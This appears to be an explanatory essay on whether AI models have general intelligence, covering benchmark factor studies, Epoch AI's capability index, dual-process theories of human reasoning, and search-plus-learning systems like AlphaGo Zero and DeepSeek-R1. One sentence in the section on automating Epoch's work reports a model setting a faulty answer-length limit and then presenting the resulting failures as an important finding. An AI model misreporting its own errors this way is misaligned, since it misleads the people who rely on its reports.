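| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
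| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor: 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor: 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | First component: 90%, or 77% without the trend over time |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because Krakauer used principal components and the others used factor analysis. With only five tests, a component's share is noticeably higher than a factor's would be.

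Burnell and colleagues interpret their three factors as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, which here means predicting the next piece of a text. They conclude that the abilities of language models are "not monolithic", partly because training a model to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning but worse prediction of ordinary text.

However, scores on the 27 tasks still correlated at 0.56 on average, which is higher than the usual figure for people. The comprehension factor correlated with the reasoning factor at 0.51 and with the language modelling factor at 0.43. These correlations are compatible with a general factor above the three, which is how many psychologists describe human abilities. The statistical model also fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with only 29 language models. The study is decent evidence that language models have partly separate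 abilities, but it doesn't rule out a general ability.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* is somewhat cautious about its single factor. It interprets the 75 percent as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that popular benchmarks largely measure the same thing. Both could be true. Psychologists would also find one very strong factor if they tested people only with crosswords.

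### Models that resemble one another

Models from 2025 almost always beat models from 2020 on almost every task, so any two benchmarks will also correlate if a study covers enough years. To correct for this, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analysed only how far each model was above or below the line. This reduced the first component's share from 90 to 77 percent, so much of the correlation remains even among models of similar age.

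Krakauer also compared generations of models. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 77 percent for those released in the following six months. Krakauer attributes the fall to laboratories starting to specialise, training some models to reason at length and others to write code. That may be right, but each group contained only seven models, and a few unusual ones could produce a fall of this size.

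Krakauer also found that after the general component was subtracted from the scores, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. This does not show that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, because the subtraction itself tends to make the correlations negative. If a teacher subtracts a student's average mark from each of five marks, the results must add up to zero, so a subject above the average has to have others below it. With five similar tests, the remainders would correlate at −0.25 on average even if no model traded one ability for another. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with programming.

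Even after the effect of time is removed, the models are not independent, because most of them use the same basic design and learn from overlapping collections of internet text. If that text contains a lot of both law and medicine, a model that learns more from it will get better at both, whether or not the two require any of the same skills. Developers also know which benchmarks people watch and work to raise scores on all of them, which, as Krakauer points out, has no real equivalent in human testing. The 591 models in the largest study may therefore amount to far fewer independent cases.

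Models also differ in size, and Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's general factor score and its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. So an AI system's scores on different tests probably do have common causes, such as size and the amount of training. But these causes are more like a school's budget than a mental ability, since a rich school can do well in every subject by hiring a separate teacher for each. Ilić and Gignac avoid calling their factor "intelligence" for a related reason. They think models may have achieved their scores mainly through what they learned in training, not through an ability to handle new problems.

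A factor that accounts for most of the variance is also fairly weak evidence of a real capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) includes model size in its analysis and checks how well the estimated capabilities predict scores left out of that analysis. This is a better test, because a summary of old scores is not much use unless it helps predict new ones.

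### Epoch AI's capability index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the common pattern in benchmark scores to rate models on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which rates benchmarks as well as models, much as chess websites rate puzzles as well as players. Each benchmark has a curve that gives the expected score for a model at any point on the scale, so researchers can compare an old model with a new one even if the two were never tested on the same benchmark.

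Benchmark results give good reason to think that such a scale captures something. Epoch AI compared models' rankings on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Epoch cautions that some correlations are high only because the models were released years apart.

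The order of scores on the index means more than the distances between them. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. The statistical method sets the size of the steps, so a ten-point gain on the index isn't a fixed quantity of general intelligence.

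Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component explained only about half the variance in a larger and more varied set of benchmarks. A second, much weaker component was high for models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI. This second component was only borderline statistically significant, but it matched what people already believed about Anthropic's priorities.

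The post then offers two explanations of the main component. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, but developers work on them all because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. Epoch AI counts the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

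This distinction matters more for some definitions of AGI than for others. A system that learned each job separately could still qualify under OpenAI's charter, but it might not under ARC Prize's definition, because in a contingent world a model could have thousands of skills without learning new ones any faster. Both definitions remain coherent in either world.

To find out whether AI models have a single general ability, Epoch suggests giving them an unusual test that they have not trained for and seeing whether the results match their general capability. But it is hard to know what they have trained for. A test can also be too hard to be useful, as ARC-AGI-3 was at first, because scores that are all close to zero vary too little to show a correlation.

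### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject a single scale of intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to achieve goals in environments, but they see no correct way to divide up the goals and environments or decide how much each should count. A chatbot might rank above a person under one reasonable set of weights and below that person under another equally reasonable set.

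Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange" because its strengths and weaknesses don't come in the combinations we are used to. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, but an image classifier mislabels it completely. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the classifier never understood anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite 2019 experiments indicating that classifiers respond consistently to real features of images that people can't see. They compare the mistakes to optical illusions, which nobody regards as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

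Neither one absurd failure nor one success shows whether a system has broad ability. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but those tests are informative about people because people's scores correlate with their other abilities. A person who scores well can probably also run errands and remember a conversation from yesterday, but we cannot assume the same of a machine that scores well.

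Their paper overstates its case in places. It relies on the psychologist Howard Gardner for the claim that different human skills correlate poorly, but average correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 are not poor. Systems can also sometimes be ranked without a correct set of weights. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten of the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues measured, and higher on seven of them, so it ranks higher with any positive weights. The ranking depends on the weights only when each system is better than the other at something, as with people and current AI models.

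The strong general factor in language models does not really conflict with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view, because factor analysis can't detect a weakness that every test-taker shares. If all models scored zero for storing new memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, a test of this ability would add no variance, so it would not affect the general factor. Models could therefore rank consistently on a single scale and still be very strange compared with people.

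Chilson and Schwitzgebel nevertheless keep the term "general intelligence", which they describe as a matter of degree and relative to the goals and environments of interest. They want to drop the idea of a progression from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence, but their argument gives no reason to think that the concept of broad ability is contradictory.

### A tie on the index and a gap at work

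Correlations as high as those in the factor studies still allow a model's scores to differ a lot between tests. If two tests correlate at 0.73, knowing a model's score on one reduces the uncertainty about its score on the other by only about a third. Even the leading models have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra set a record on the mathematics version, but Fable led by 167 to 164 on the software engineering version.

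Epoch has also tested models on its own staff's work, such as designing charts, analysing data and planning research. Graders check the results against the requirements a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100 percent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Astra and Fable 5.1 each averaged 65 percent. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In one experiment, Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22 percent of the runs produced no answer, and then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

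The next versions of the two models scored nearly the same on the index, but they no longer performed similarly at work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees.

A gap of 17 points is large, but it comes from one small organisation. The October test had just 11 tasks, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, so a 50-point advantage on four of them is enough to put one model 18 points ahead overall. The result shows that the index is a poor guide to some kinds of work, but not that Fable is better at work in general. It also doesn't refute a common factor, because such a factor doesn't imply that models with equal scores are equally good at everything.

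## Fast and slow thinking in people

Test scores measure how well people do on different tasks, but not how they reach their answers. According to dual-process theory, people reach them through the interaction of fast and slow thinking. Some psychologists have based accounts of intelligence on this theory, while others doubt that there are two distinct kinds of thinking.

### The bat-and-ball problem

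A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents, and many give that as their answer. But then the bat would cost $1.10, and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05. Shane Frederick published the problem in 2005 as part of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short questions that each have a tempting wrong answer.

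The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made the problem famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. In his account, System 1 produces the answer 10 cents, and System 2 could easily check it but often doesn't. In a passage quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, he concludes that many people trust their intuitions too much and avoid mental effort because they find it mildly unpleasant.

Theories like Kahneman's are "default-interventionist", a term Jonathan Evans coined. Fast processing supplies a default answer, and slow processing may intervene to change it. Other theorists think both kinds of processing start together and compete. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, object that people would then have to wait for the slow process before acting on a fast answer, and would waste a scarce mental resource on questions that don't need it.

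### Defining features

That resource is working memory, the ability to keep a few things in mind while using them. Evans and Keith Stanovich, who both helped to develop dual-process theory, wrote their paper to defend it against a growing number of critics. According to Social Science Space's *Paper to Advance Debate on Dual Process Theories Genuinely Advanced Debate* (2024), it became the second most cited paper of 2013 in any journal from its publisher, Sage. It separates the features that define each kind of processing from those that merely tend to accompany it:

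| | Type 1 (fast) | Type 2 (slow) |
|---|---|---|
| **Defining** | Runs by itself once something triggers it, without needing working memory | Needs working memory and can simulate imagined situations |
| **Common but not essential** | Fast, unconscious, prone to bias, unrelated to cognitive ability | Slow, conscious, more often correct, related to cognitive ability |

Reading is a good example of Type 1 processing, because a fluent reader who looks at the word "bat" can't help reading it. Type 2 processing depends on what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. To check the answer of 10 cents, someone has to suppose that the ball costs 10 cents, work out that the total would be $1.20, and remember throughout that the 10 cents is only a supposition. People use the same ability when they plan a holiday or imagine losing an argument.

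The names "fast" and "slow" are slightly misleading, because speed does not define either type of processing. Someone can deliberate quickly and carelessly. Type 1 processing can also be right, and Type 2 wrong. Evans and Stanovich think quick judgements work well in "benign" environments, where people have practised a lot with reliable cues. Quick judgements work badly where the cues are unfamiliar, or where someone has arranged them to exploit such judgements, as supermarkets do when they plan their floor space.

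Evans and Stanovich have also stopped using the terms System 1 and System 2, because "System 1" suggests a single system. They think Type 1 processing comes from many separate systems, including emotional reactions, skills practised until they are automatic, and perhaps mechanisms that evolved for particular problems. If they are right, fast processing is a collection of specialised systems, and the main candidate for something general is the working memory that slow processing uses for every subject.

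### Stanovich and Kaufman on intelligence

Stanovich and his colleague Richard West studied why some people avoid mistakes that most people make. One problem they used was the selection task, in which four cards show A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The correct answer is A and 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Many people choose A and 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule. Only about 10 percent answer correctly.

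People with higher intelligence scores are more likely to solve the Wason selection task. But Stanovich and West found that this link largely disappears in some versions with realistic content, such as checking whether drinkers are old enough. Evans and Stanovich conclude that intelligence helps when a problem requires difficult abstract reasoning, but matters much less when familiar cues suggest the right answer.

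Ability is only part of the explanation, because people also have to be inclined to use it. Stanovich therefore divides slow processing into an algorithmic mind and a reflective mind. The algorithmic mind holds back a first answer and reasons about alternatives, and it varies with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on prior knowledge. The reflective mind sets goals and decides whether this work is worth doing. It varies with thinking dispositions, such as a habit of collecting evidence before making up one's mind. Stanovich calls the many fast systems the autonomous mind, and thinks people differ relatively little in it.

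In the bat-and-ball problem, the autonomous mind produces the answer 10 cents, the reflective mind prompts a check, and the algorithmic mind carries it out. These three "minds" are levels of control. A very clever person might still fail by not thinking to check, and a careful person might check but get the algebra wrong.

A 2010 experiment by Evans and colleagues supports distinguishing the ability to reason from the disposition to use it. Participants with higher ability resisted the influence of their beliefs better than others did, but only when they were instructed to reason logically. This suggests that they had the ability but didn't always use it. If so, intelligence tests measure only part of what people need to reason well, because they test ability while giving everyone a strong reason to use it.

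The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman gives fast processing a larger part in his dual-process theory of human intelligence, published in 2011. He thinks intelligence consists of goal-directed thought, which requires deliberate attention, and spontaneous thought, which includes daydreaming, flashes of insight and implicit learning. Implicit learning is picking up patterns without trying or noticing, as children do with the grammar of their first language. He also thinks intelligent people can switch between the two kinds of thought as the situation requires.

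In 2010 Kaufman and colleagues tested implicit learning in 153 students at a selective English college. The students pressed keys to show where a mark appeared on a screen. The positions usually followed a hidden sequence, and students who had picked it up without realising responded faster when the mark followed it. Implicit learning was only weakly related to general intelligence. The ability to memorise pairs of words deliberately was more strongly related to it. Implicit learning was also unrelated to working memory, but it predicted the students' results in French and German exams.

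Kaufman's result suggests that people differ in a useful fast ability that is largely independent of g, the general factor in test scores. That conflicts with Stanovich's view that people differ little in fast processing. But the ability's relationship with g may be stronger than it looks. Tests of implicit learning tend to give unreliable scores, which lowers every correlation. If one test had a reliability of 0.4 and the other 0.9, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.3. Students at a selective college also vary less in intelligence than people in general, which lowers correlations further. The exam results are harder to attribute to unreliable scores, which would normally weaken such a link rather than create one.

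### Answering the same question twice

Default-interventionist theories predict that people who solve the bat-and-ball problem first think of 10 cents and then correct themselves. For a long time the evidence for this was indirect. Correct answers usually take longer than wrong ones, but the people who give them might deliberate from the start, without first thinking of 10 cents.

Valerie Thompson and colleagues developed a more direct method in 2011. Participants give the first answer that comes to mind, then see the problem again and take as long as they like before giving a final answer. Thompson's participants spent little time on the second answer and rarely changed the first. But some of them may have ignored the instruction to answer at once.

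Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, tried to prevent this in four experiments. In the first, they simply told 101 people to answer immediately. In the second, they set a strict deadline for the first answer. In the third, they gave people another task at the same time to occupy their working memory, and in the fourth, they combined the deadline with the extra task.

Some of the problems set a stereotype against a statistic. For example, 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers attend an event, and people must judge whether a "strong" attendee is more likely to be a boxer or a technician. Even if all five boxers are strong, a technician is the better guess as long as more than 5 technicians are strong too, but many people say a boxer.

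Many people whose final answer was correct had also been correct the first time, whereas under default-interventionist theories their first answer would nearly always have been wrong. They gave their correct first answers quickly and confidently, so most were probably not guesses. The results hardly varied between the four experiments, which suggests that people were not deliberating before the first answer. If they had been, the deadline and the extra task should have made a clear difference.

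Wim De Neys and Bence Bago then reported seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem itself in *The Smart System 1* (2019). They again found that many people who solved it had been right from the start. In this paper and several later studies, more than half of the correct final answers followed a correct first answer.

That share can be misleading, because it leaves out everyone who gets the problem wrong. Suppose 20 people in 100 end up with the right answer and 12 of them had it at first. Then 60 percent of the correct answers came quickly, but only 12 percent of the group had a correct intuition. Raoelison and de Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave people problems of this kind repeatedly, and most gave wrong first and final answers throughout. The few who learned to correct themselves began immediately to give correct first answers to later problems.

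This last finding helps to explain the others. A person may need to deliberate the first time they solve a problem, and can then recognise the solution when a similar problem appears. Most adults learned the necessary algebra at school, so a correct intuition about the ball may come from slow thinking they did years earlier.

### Intelligence in the first answer

*The smart intuitor*, by Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys, found that cognitive ability correlated more strongly with giving a correct first answer (0.44) than with correcting a wrong one (0.22). Squaring these figures shows that ability accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in correct intuitions and 5 percent of the variation in correction. This suggests that intelligence does not mainly help people by correcting their intuitions. The comparison may somewhat understate the importance of correction, because people who are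 right at once have fewer mistakes left to correct.

Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018), in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They asked people to judge some arguments by logic and others by whether the conclusion was believable. One argument had the premises "All cannons are pooblings" and "No pooblings are weapons", and the conclusion that some cannons are weapons, which is believable but doesn't follow. If belief comes first and logic takes effort, belief should interfere with judgements about logic more than the reverse.

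This was true of people with lower ability, but people with higher ability found it harder to ignore the logic than to ignore their beliefs. The first experiment tested 112 people on logical arguments. The second tested 224 on problems like the one about the boxers, half of them under a strict deadline, and the pattern was the same with and without it.

These experiments used fairly simple problems. Thompson and colleagues note that as the logic gets harder, the pattern reverses and beliefs disturb logical judgements more. Practice can make a simple rule automatic, but hardly anyone has an instant intuition about 220 × 30, although most adults can work it out in a few steps. So the experiments show that intuition can handle more than older theories allowed, but not that it can replace deliberation on truly new or hard problems.

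The first answers may have involved some deliberation. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, concedes that the theory doesn't specify how many seconds it takes for intuition to end and deliberation to begin, so a defender can always say that the deadline was too generous. But the same problem affects the earlier experiments that supported the theory, which also relied on deadlines and extra tasks. De Neys cites a large study of many such problems in which these constraints reduced accuracy only from 62 to 52 percent.

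Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, makes the more basic objection that experiments that set two processes against each other show which one interferes with the other, but little about what each could do alone. This is a good reason for caution about claims that intuition "knows logic". For example, someone might learn that the obvious answer to this kind of puzzle is usually wrong and choose another without doing any algebra.

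### Whether there are really two kinds

Some critics reject the whole distinction. In 2009 Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul wrote that two-system theories "lack conceptual clarity" and rest on inadequate evidence. Their main argument is that the features usually listed for each system don't always occur together. An experienced typist, for example, types on purpose, which is a feature of slow processing, but without effort, which is a feature of fast processing.

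Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out in 2011 that six pairs of features, such as fast or slow and conscious or unconscious, can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. A strict two-system theory would allow only two of them. In 2018, David Melnikoff and John Bargh called the division into two types a convenient myth. They argued that psychologists had assumed that the features go together without properly testing whether they do.

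Evans and Stanovich had already agreed in 2013 that the features often don't occur together. They replied that no theory in psychology could meet a standard that allowed only 2 of 64 combinations of features, and that a real distinction needs only one feature that always separates the two kinds. They use whether a process runs by itself or depends on working memory. The typist's finger movements therefore count as Type 1, even though the decision to type a letter may be Type 2.

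Evans and Stanovich also offer evidence that the distinction is real. In one set of experiments, people judged whether conclusions followed from their premises. They accepted 71 percent of invalid arguments with believable conclusions but only 10 percent of invalid arguments with unbelievable ones. Time pressure increased the influence of belief. Evans and Stanovich argue that if time pressure merely made the task harder, people would have guessed at random, so belief would have mattered less.

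That argument counts against a single process that simply breaks down under pressure, but less against one that falls back on easier rules when time is short, which is how Kruglanski and Gigerenzer explain such results. Evans and Stanovich answer that people can usually explain how they reached a correct answer, but never say that they accepted an argument because they liked its conclusion. They also cite brain scans in which different regions are active when people follow logic and when they follow belief. The scans are weaker evidence than they seem, since a single process used in two ways could also involve different regions.

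*Only One?* (2013), a commentary on their paper, argues that their model resembles the single-process theory they oppose. This objection has some merit, because the amount of working memory people use varies continuously. Someone adding 7 and 5, for example, may half remember the answer and half work it out. The boundary between the two kinds may therefore be vague, but reading a word is still clearly different from planning a wedding.

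The claim that general intelligence comes from combining fast and slow thinking requires only that people can answer some questions from experience with little effort and work on others with more effort, which few critics would deny. It does not require two separate systems in the brain.

### De Neys's revised model

De Neys leaves open whether there are two kinds of processing or one that varies by degree. He criticises the assumption that some answers are available only through deliberation, which he calls exclusivity. It leads to a paradox, because slow processing is supposed to intervene when its answer conflicts with the fast one, but a person would need to have already worked out the slow answer to detect the conflict.

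His solution is that fast processing can produce several competing intuitions, each with a strength between 0 and 1. Uncertainty depends on how close the two strongest are:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. If U rises above a threshold, the person starts to deliberate. Here is how this could work for three people facing the bat-and-ball problem, with invented strengths and a threshold of 0.7:

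| Person | Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | U | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has forgotten most algebra | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Answers 10 cents |
| Remembers some algebra | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Stops to think |
| Has solved many such problems | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | Answers 5 cents |

Suppose the second person now works out that 10 cents would make the total $1.20, and the strength of the 10-cent intuition falls to 0.2. U drops to 0.4, and the person stops deliberating. A completely unfamiliar problem prompts no intuitions, so both strengths are 0, U is 1, and the person has to deliberate.

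The model explains why some people seem to sense that they are making a mistake. De Neys describes a game in which drawing a red marble wins a prize. Players can draw from a small tray with 1 red marble in 10 or a large tray with 9 in 100. Many prefer the large tray because it has more red marbles, although the small one gives a better chance of winning. In most studies of problems like this, people who give the wrong answer take longer and feel less confident than they do when the tempting answer is also correct, as it would be if the large tray had 11 red marbles. People who answer wrongly may have a correct intuition that is too weak to make them stop and think.

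Nobody can yet measure the strengths or the threshold directly, so a researcher could choose values after an experiment to fit almost any result, as with the invented numbers in the table. The formula is therefore more useful as a statement of the idea than as a tested law.

Some psychologists think De Neys is attacking a view that nobody now holds. *A good architecture for fast and slow thinking* (2023) grants that older work overemphasized correction, but argues that no recent theory of reasoning depends heavily on exclusivity. Others think exclusivity holds in some areas. *A view from mindreading on fast-and-slow thinking* (Low, Butterfill and Michael, 2023) finds abundant evidence for it in research on how people work out what others believe. So fast processing may be able to learn simple arithmetic and logic but still have fixed limits elsewhere.

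### The combination as a source of general intelligence

Evidence from people indicates that slow thinking is important for dealing with new problems. When people have no useful intuition, they can only deliberate, guess or ask someone. Evans and Stanovich argue that hypothetical thought made science, engineering and literature possible. These are largely the achievements Hassabis cites as proof that brains are general.

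Slow thinking also depends on fast thinking. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020) points out that people facing a huge number of possible solutions don't examine them all, because intuition directs their attention to the promising ones. Practice also turns slow solutions into fast ones, which frees people's limited working memory for something new. For example, a child who no longer has to sound out each letter can think more about the story.

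This is a plausible explanation of how a limited mind can learn so many things, but the experiments described here did not test it. They used puzzles about logic, probability and arithmetic, most designed to have a tempting wrong answer. They also compared people with one another, and every participant could think both fast and slowly. Such comparisons can show why one person reasons better than another, but not why people in general can learn to cook, sail and do algebra.

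Comparisons with other animals suggest that having both fast and slow processes is not enough for general intelligence. Evans and Stanovich accept that other mammals have a rudimentary form of controlled thought alongside their automatic responses, yet no other mammal does algebra. They attribute the difference to our much greater capacity for hypothetical thought, together with language and larger frontal lobes. If they are right, the quality of the slow process and the resources it can use, such as language, matter at least as much as having both processes.

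## How AI systems combine fast judgement with slow search and reasoning

Engineers have combined fast and slow processing in two main ways. Game-playing programs use a neural network to guide a search through possible moves, and language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Engineers can switch off the slow process to see what the machine can do without it, which psychologists can't do with a person.

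*Learning to Play* (2026) matches the two schools of AI research, learning and planning, to Kahneman's System 1 and System 2. Booch and colleagues drew a similar parallel in 2020 but called it "very loose". They thought that machine learning, like System 1, builds rough models from perceptual input, but that it lacks System 1's common sense and basic grasp of causes.

### Expert Iteration

When people study a board game, their intuition and their analysis improve each other. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, turned this into a training method called Expert Iteration. It has an "apprentice", a network that chooses a move in one pass, and an "expert", a slower program that searches through moves and replies. Each round has four steps:

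1. The apprentice plays against itself, which produces a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position for a good move.
3. A new apprentice learns to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's searches in the next round.

They tested it on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. Their expert used Monte Carlo tree search, which runs thousands of simulated games from the current position, favouring moves that have gone well so far. It then plays the move it has explored most.

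A search guided by a network won 97 percent of its games against the same search without one. The network made each search take about twice as long, but the extra time explains little of the advantage, because an unguided search with twice as many simulations won only 56 percent of its games.

An apprentice that learned how the expert had divided its simulations among all the moves was roughly 50 points stronger on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, than one that learned only which move the expert chose. The two predicted the expert's choice about equally well. When two moves are nearly as good as each other, the expert explores both, so the stronger apprentice loses little by confusing them and can concentrate on positions where a mistake would do more harm.

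The finished program, trained from only the rules of Hex, beat MoHex 1.0, a version of the program that had won every Hex tournament at the Computer Games Olympiad since 2009. It won 75 percent of games when both programs ran 10,000 simulations per move, and 59 percent when MoHex alone ran 100,000. Even without searching, later apprentice networks could outplay the expert searches that had taught earlier apprentices.

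### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind also announced in 2017, applied much the same method to Go, although the two teams had worked independently. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single network that takes the board position as input and produces a prior for each legal move and a value for the position. The prior is the probability the network gives a move before any search. The value ranges from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win.

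The program then runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and keeps following the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move, and P is the move's prior. N is the number of visits to all the moves available in the position, n is the number of visits to this one, and c sets how much the program explores. The second part of the formula is large for moves that the network rates highly but the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as the search visits them. When a simulation reaches a position that the search has not examined, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages of all the moves that led there.

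Here is one such choice between two moves, with c = 1 and nine visits in total, so √N is 3:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior (P) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Visits (n) | 8 | 1 |
| Average value (Q) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Exploration part | 0.8 × 3 / 9 = 0.27 | 0.2 × 3 / 2 = 0.30 |
| **Score** | **0.37** | **0.80** |

The next simulation follows B, even though the network's prior for A was four times as high. Earlier in the search, the prior would have mattered more. If the program had visited A once and B never, it would have counted B's value as 0, and the scores would have been 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B. B's good result comes from a single visit and could be misleading. If further visits give worse results, B's average will fall and the search can return to A.

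In training, the network learns from what the search found. Suppose 400 of the 1,600 simulations go through A and 1,200 through B. Training then pushes the network's priors for that position towards 0.25 and 0.75, so the next search will start by favouring B. It also pushes the network's value for the position towards the result of the game. DeepMind (2017) described this as AlphaGo Zero becoming "its own teacher". A new network replaces the current best one only if it wins more than 55 percent of 400 games against it.

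AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and never saw a human game. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days. Its Elo rating was 5,185 with five seconds of search per move, and 3,055 when it played without search, always choosing the move to which the network gave the highest probability.

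A player rated 200 points higher than an opponent should win about 75 percent of their games. If the scale holds for much larger gaps, the network alone, rated 2,130 points below the full program, would win about one game in 200,000 against it. The network alone was still very good, with a rating close to the 3,144 of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. That version used search and ran on 176 graphics processors.

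The Go result, where search improved a good network, and the Hex result, where a good network improved search, are strong evidence that combining the two works much better than using either alone in these games. The programs also knew the rules exactly and could work out the consequences of any sequence of moves. People seldom have this advantage outside games, because nobody can write down exact rules for how something like a divorce negotiation will unfold.

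### Trading training for search

A better-trained network can replace some of the slow search. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 Hex networks of different sizes with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. On a 9 × 9 board, a player trained with ten times as much computation could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the test-time compute, the computation it uses while playing. This ratio held until the search had shrunk to a single position.

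Jones had expected each unit of test-time compute to improve play much more than a unit of training compute, probably because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in all of them. But training has to happen only once. If training takes 1,000 units of compute and each move takes 15, using another 9,000 units on training saves about 14 units per move, which makes up for the extra training after about 640 moves.

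The estimate of how much search a given amount of training replaces comes only from Hex on a small board. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) mentions that strength also rises predictably with training in Connect Four and Pentago, but that doesn't show how much search the training replaces in those games.

Relying on training alone would probably require a very large amount of computation in larger games. Jones found that the training needed for perfect play grew sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. If that continued from 9 × 9 to 19 × 19, the size of a Go board, perfect play would require about 280 million times as much computation.

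### Written reasoning in language models

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one pass through the network. A model that answers a hard question immediately has only a few passes to work out the answer. If it first writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, each step becomes part of the input for later passes.

Definitions of fast and slow processing differ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) counts every model that writes token by token as System 2, or slow, and reserves System 1, or fast, for models that return a decision in one pass or very few. By that definition, a chatbot is using System 2 even when it instantly names the capital of France. It seems more useful to call that answer fast and keep "slow" for the extra working, though there is no sharp border between a long answer and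 a short piece of reasoning.

At first, users had to ask a model to show its reasoning, for example by adding "let's think step by step" to a question. Companies then trained models to reason without being asked. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) is one of the most detailed published accounts of this training. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, started with a general language model and trained it on problems in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a simple program could check. The company didn't show the model how to reason, but rewarded it for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer.

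For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and the training procedure compared each answer's reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, with 1 point for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct answer an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write text like the correct answers and less likely to write text like the wrong ones. If all 16 answers were wrong, every score would equal the average and the model would learn nothing from the answers' correctness. The method therefore depends on a starting model that can occasionally solve some of the problems.

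DeepSeek called the result R1-Zero. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. When it attempted each problem 16 times and its most common answer was counted, it scored 86.7 percent. Its responses also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often when rechecking a solution.

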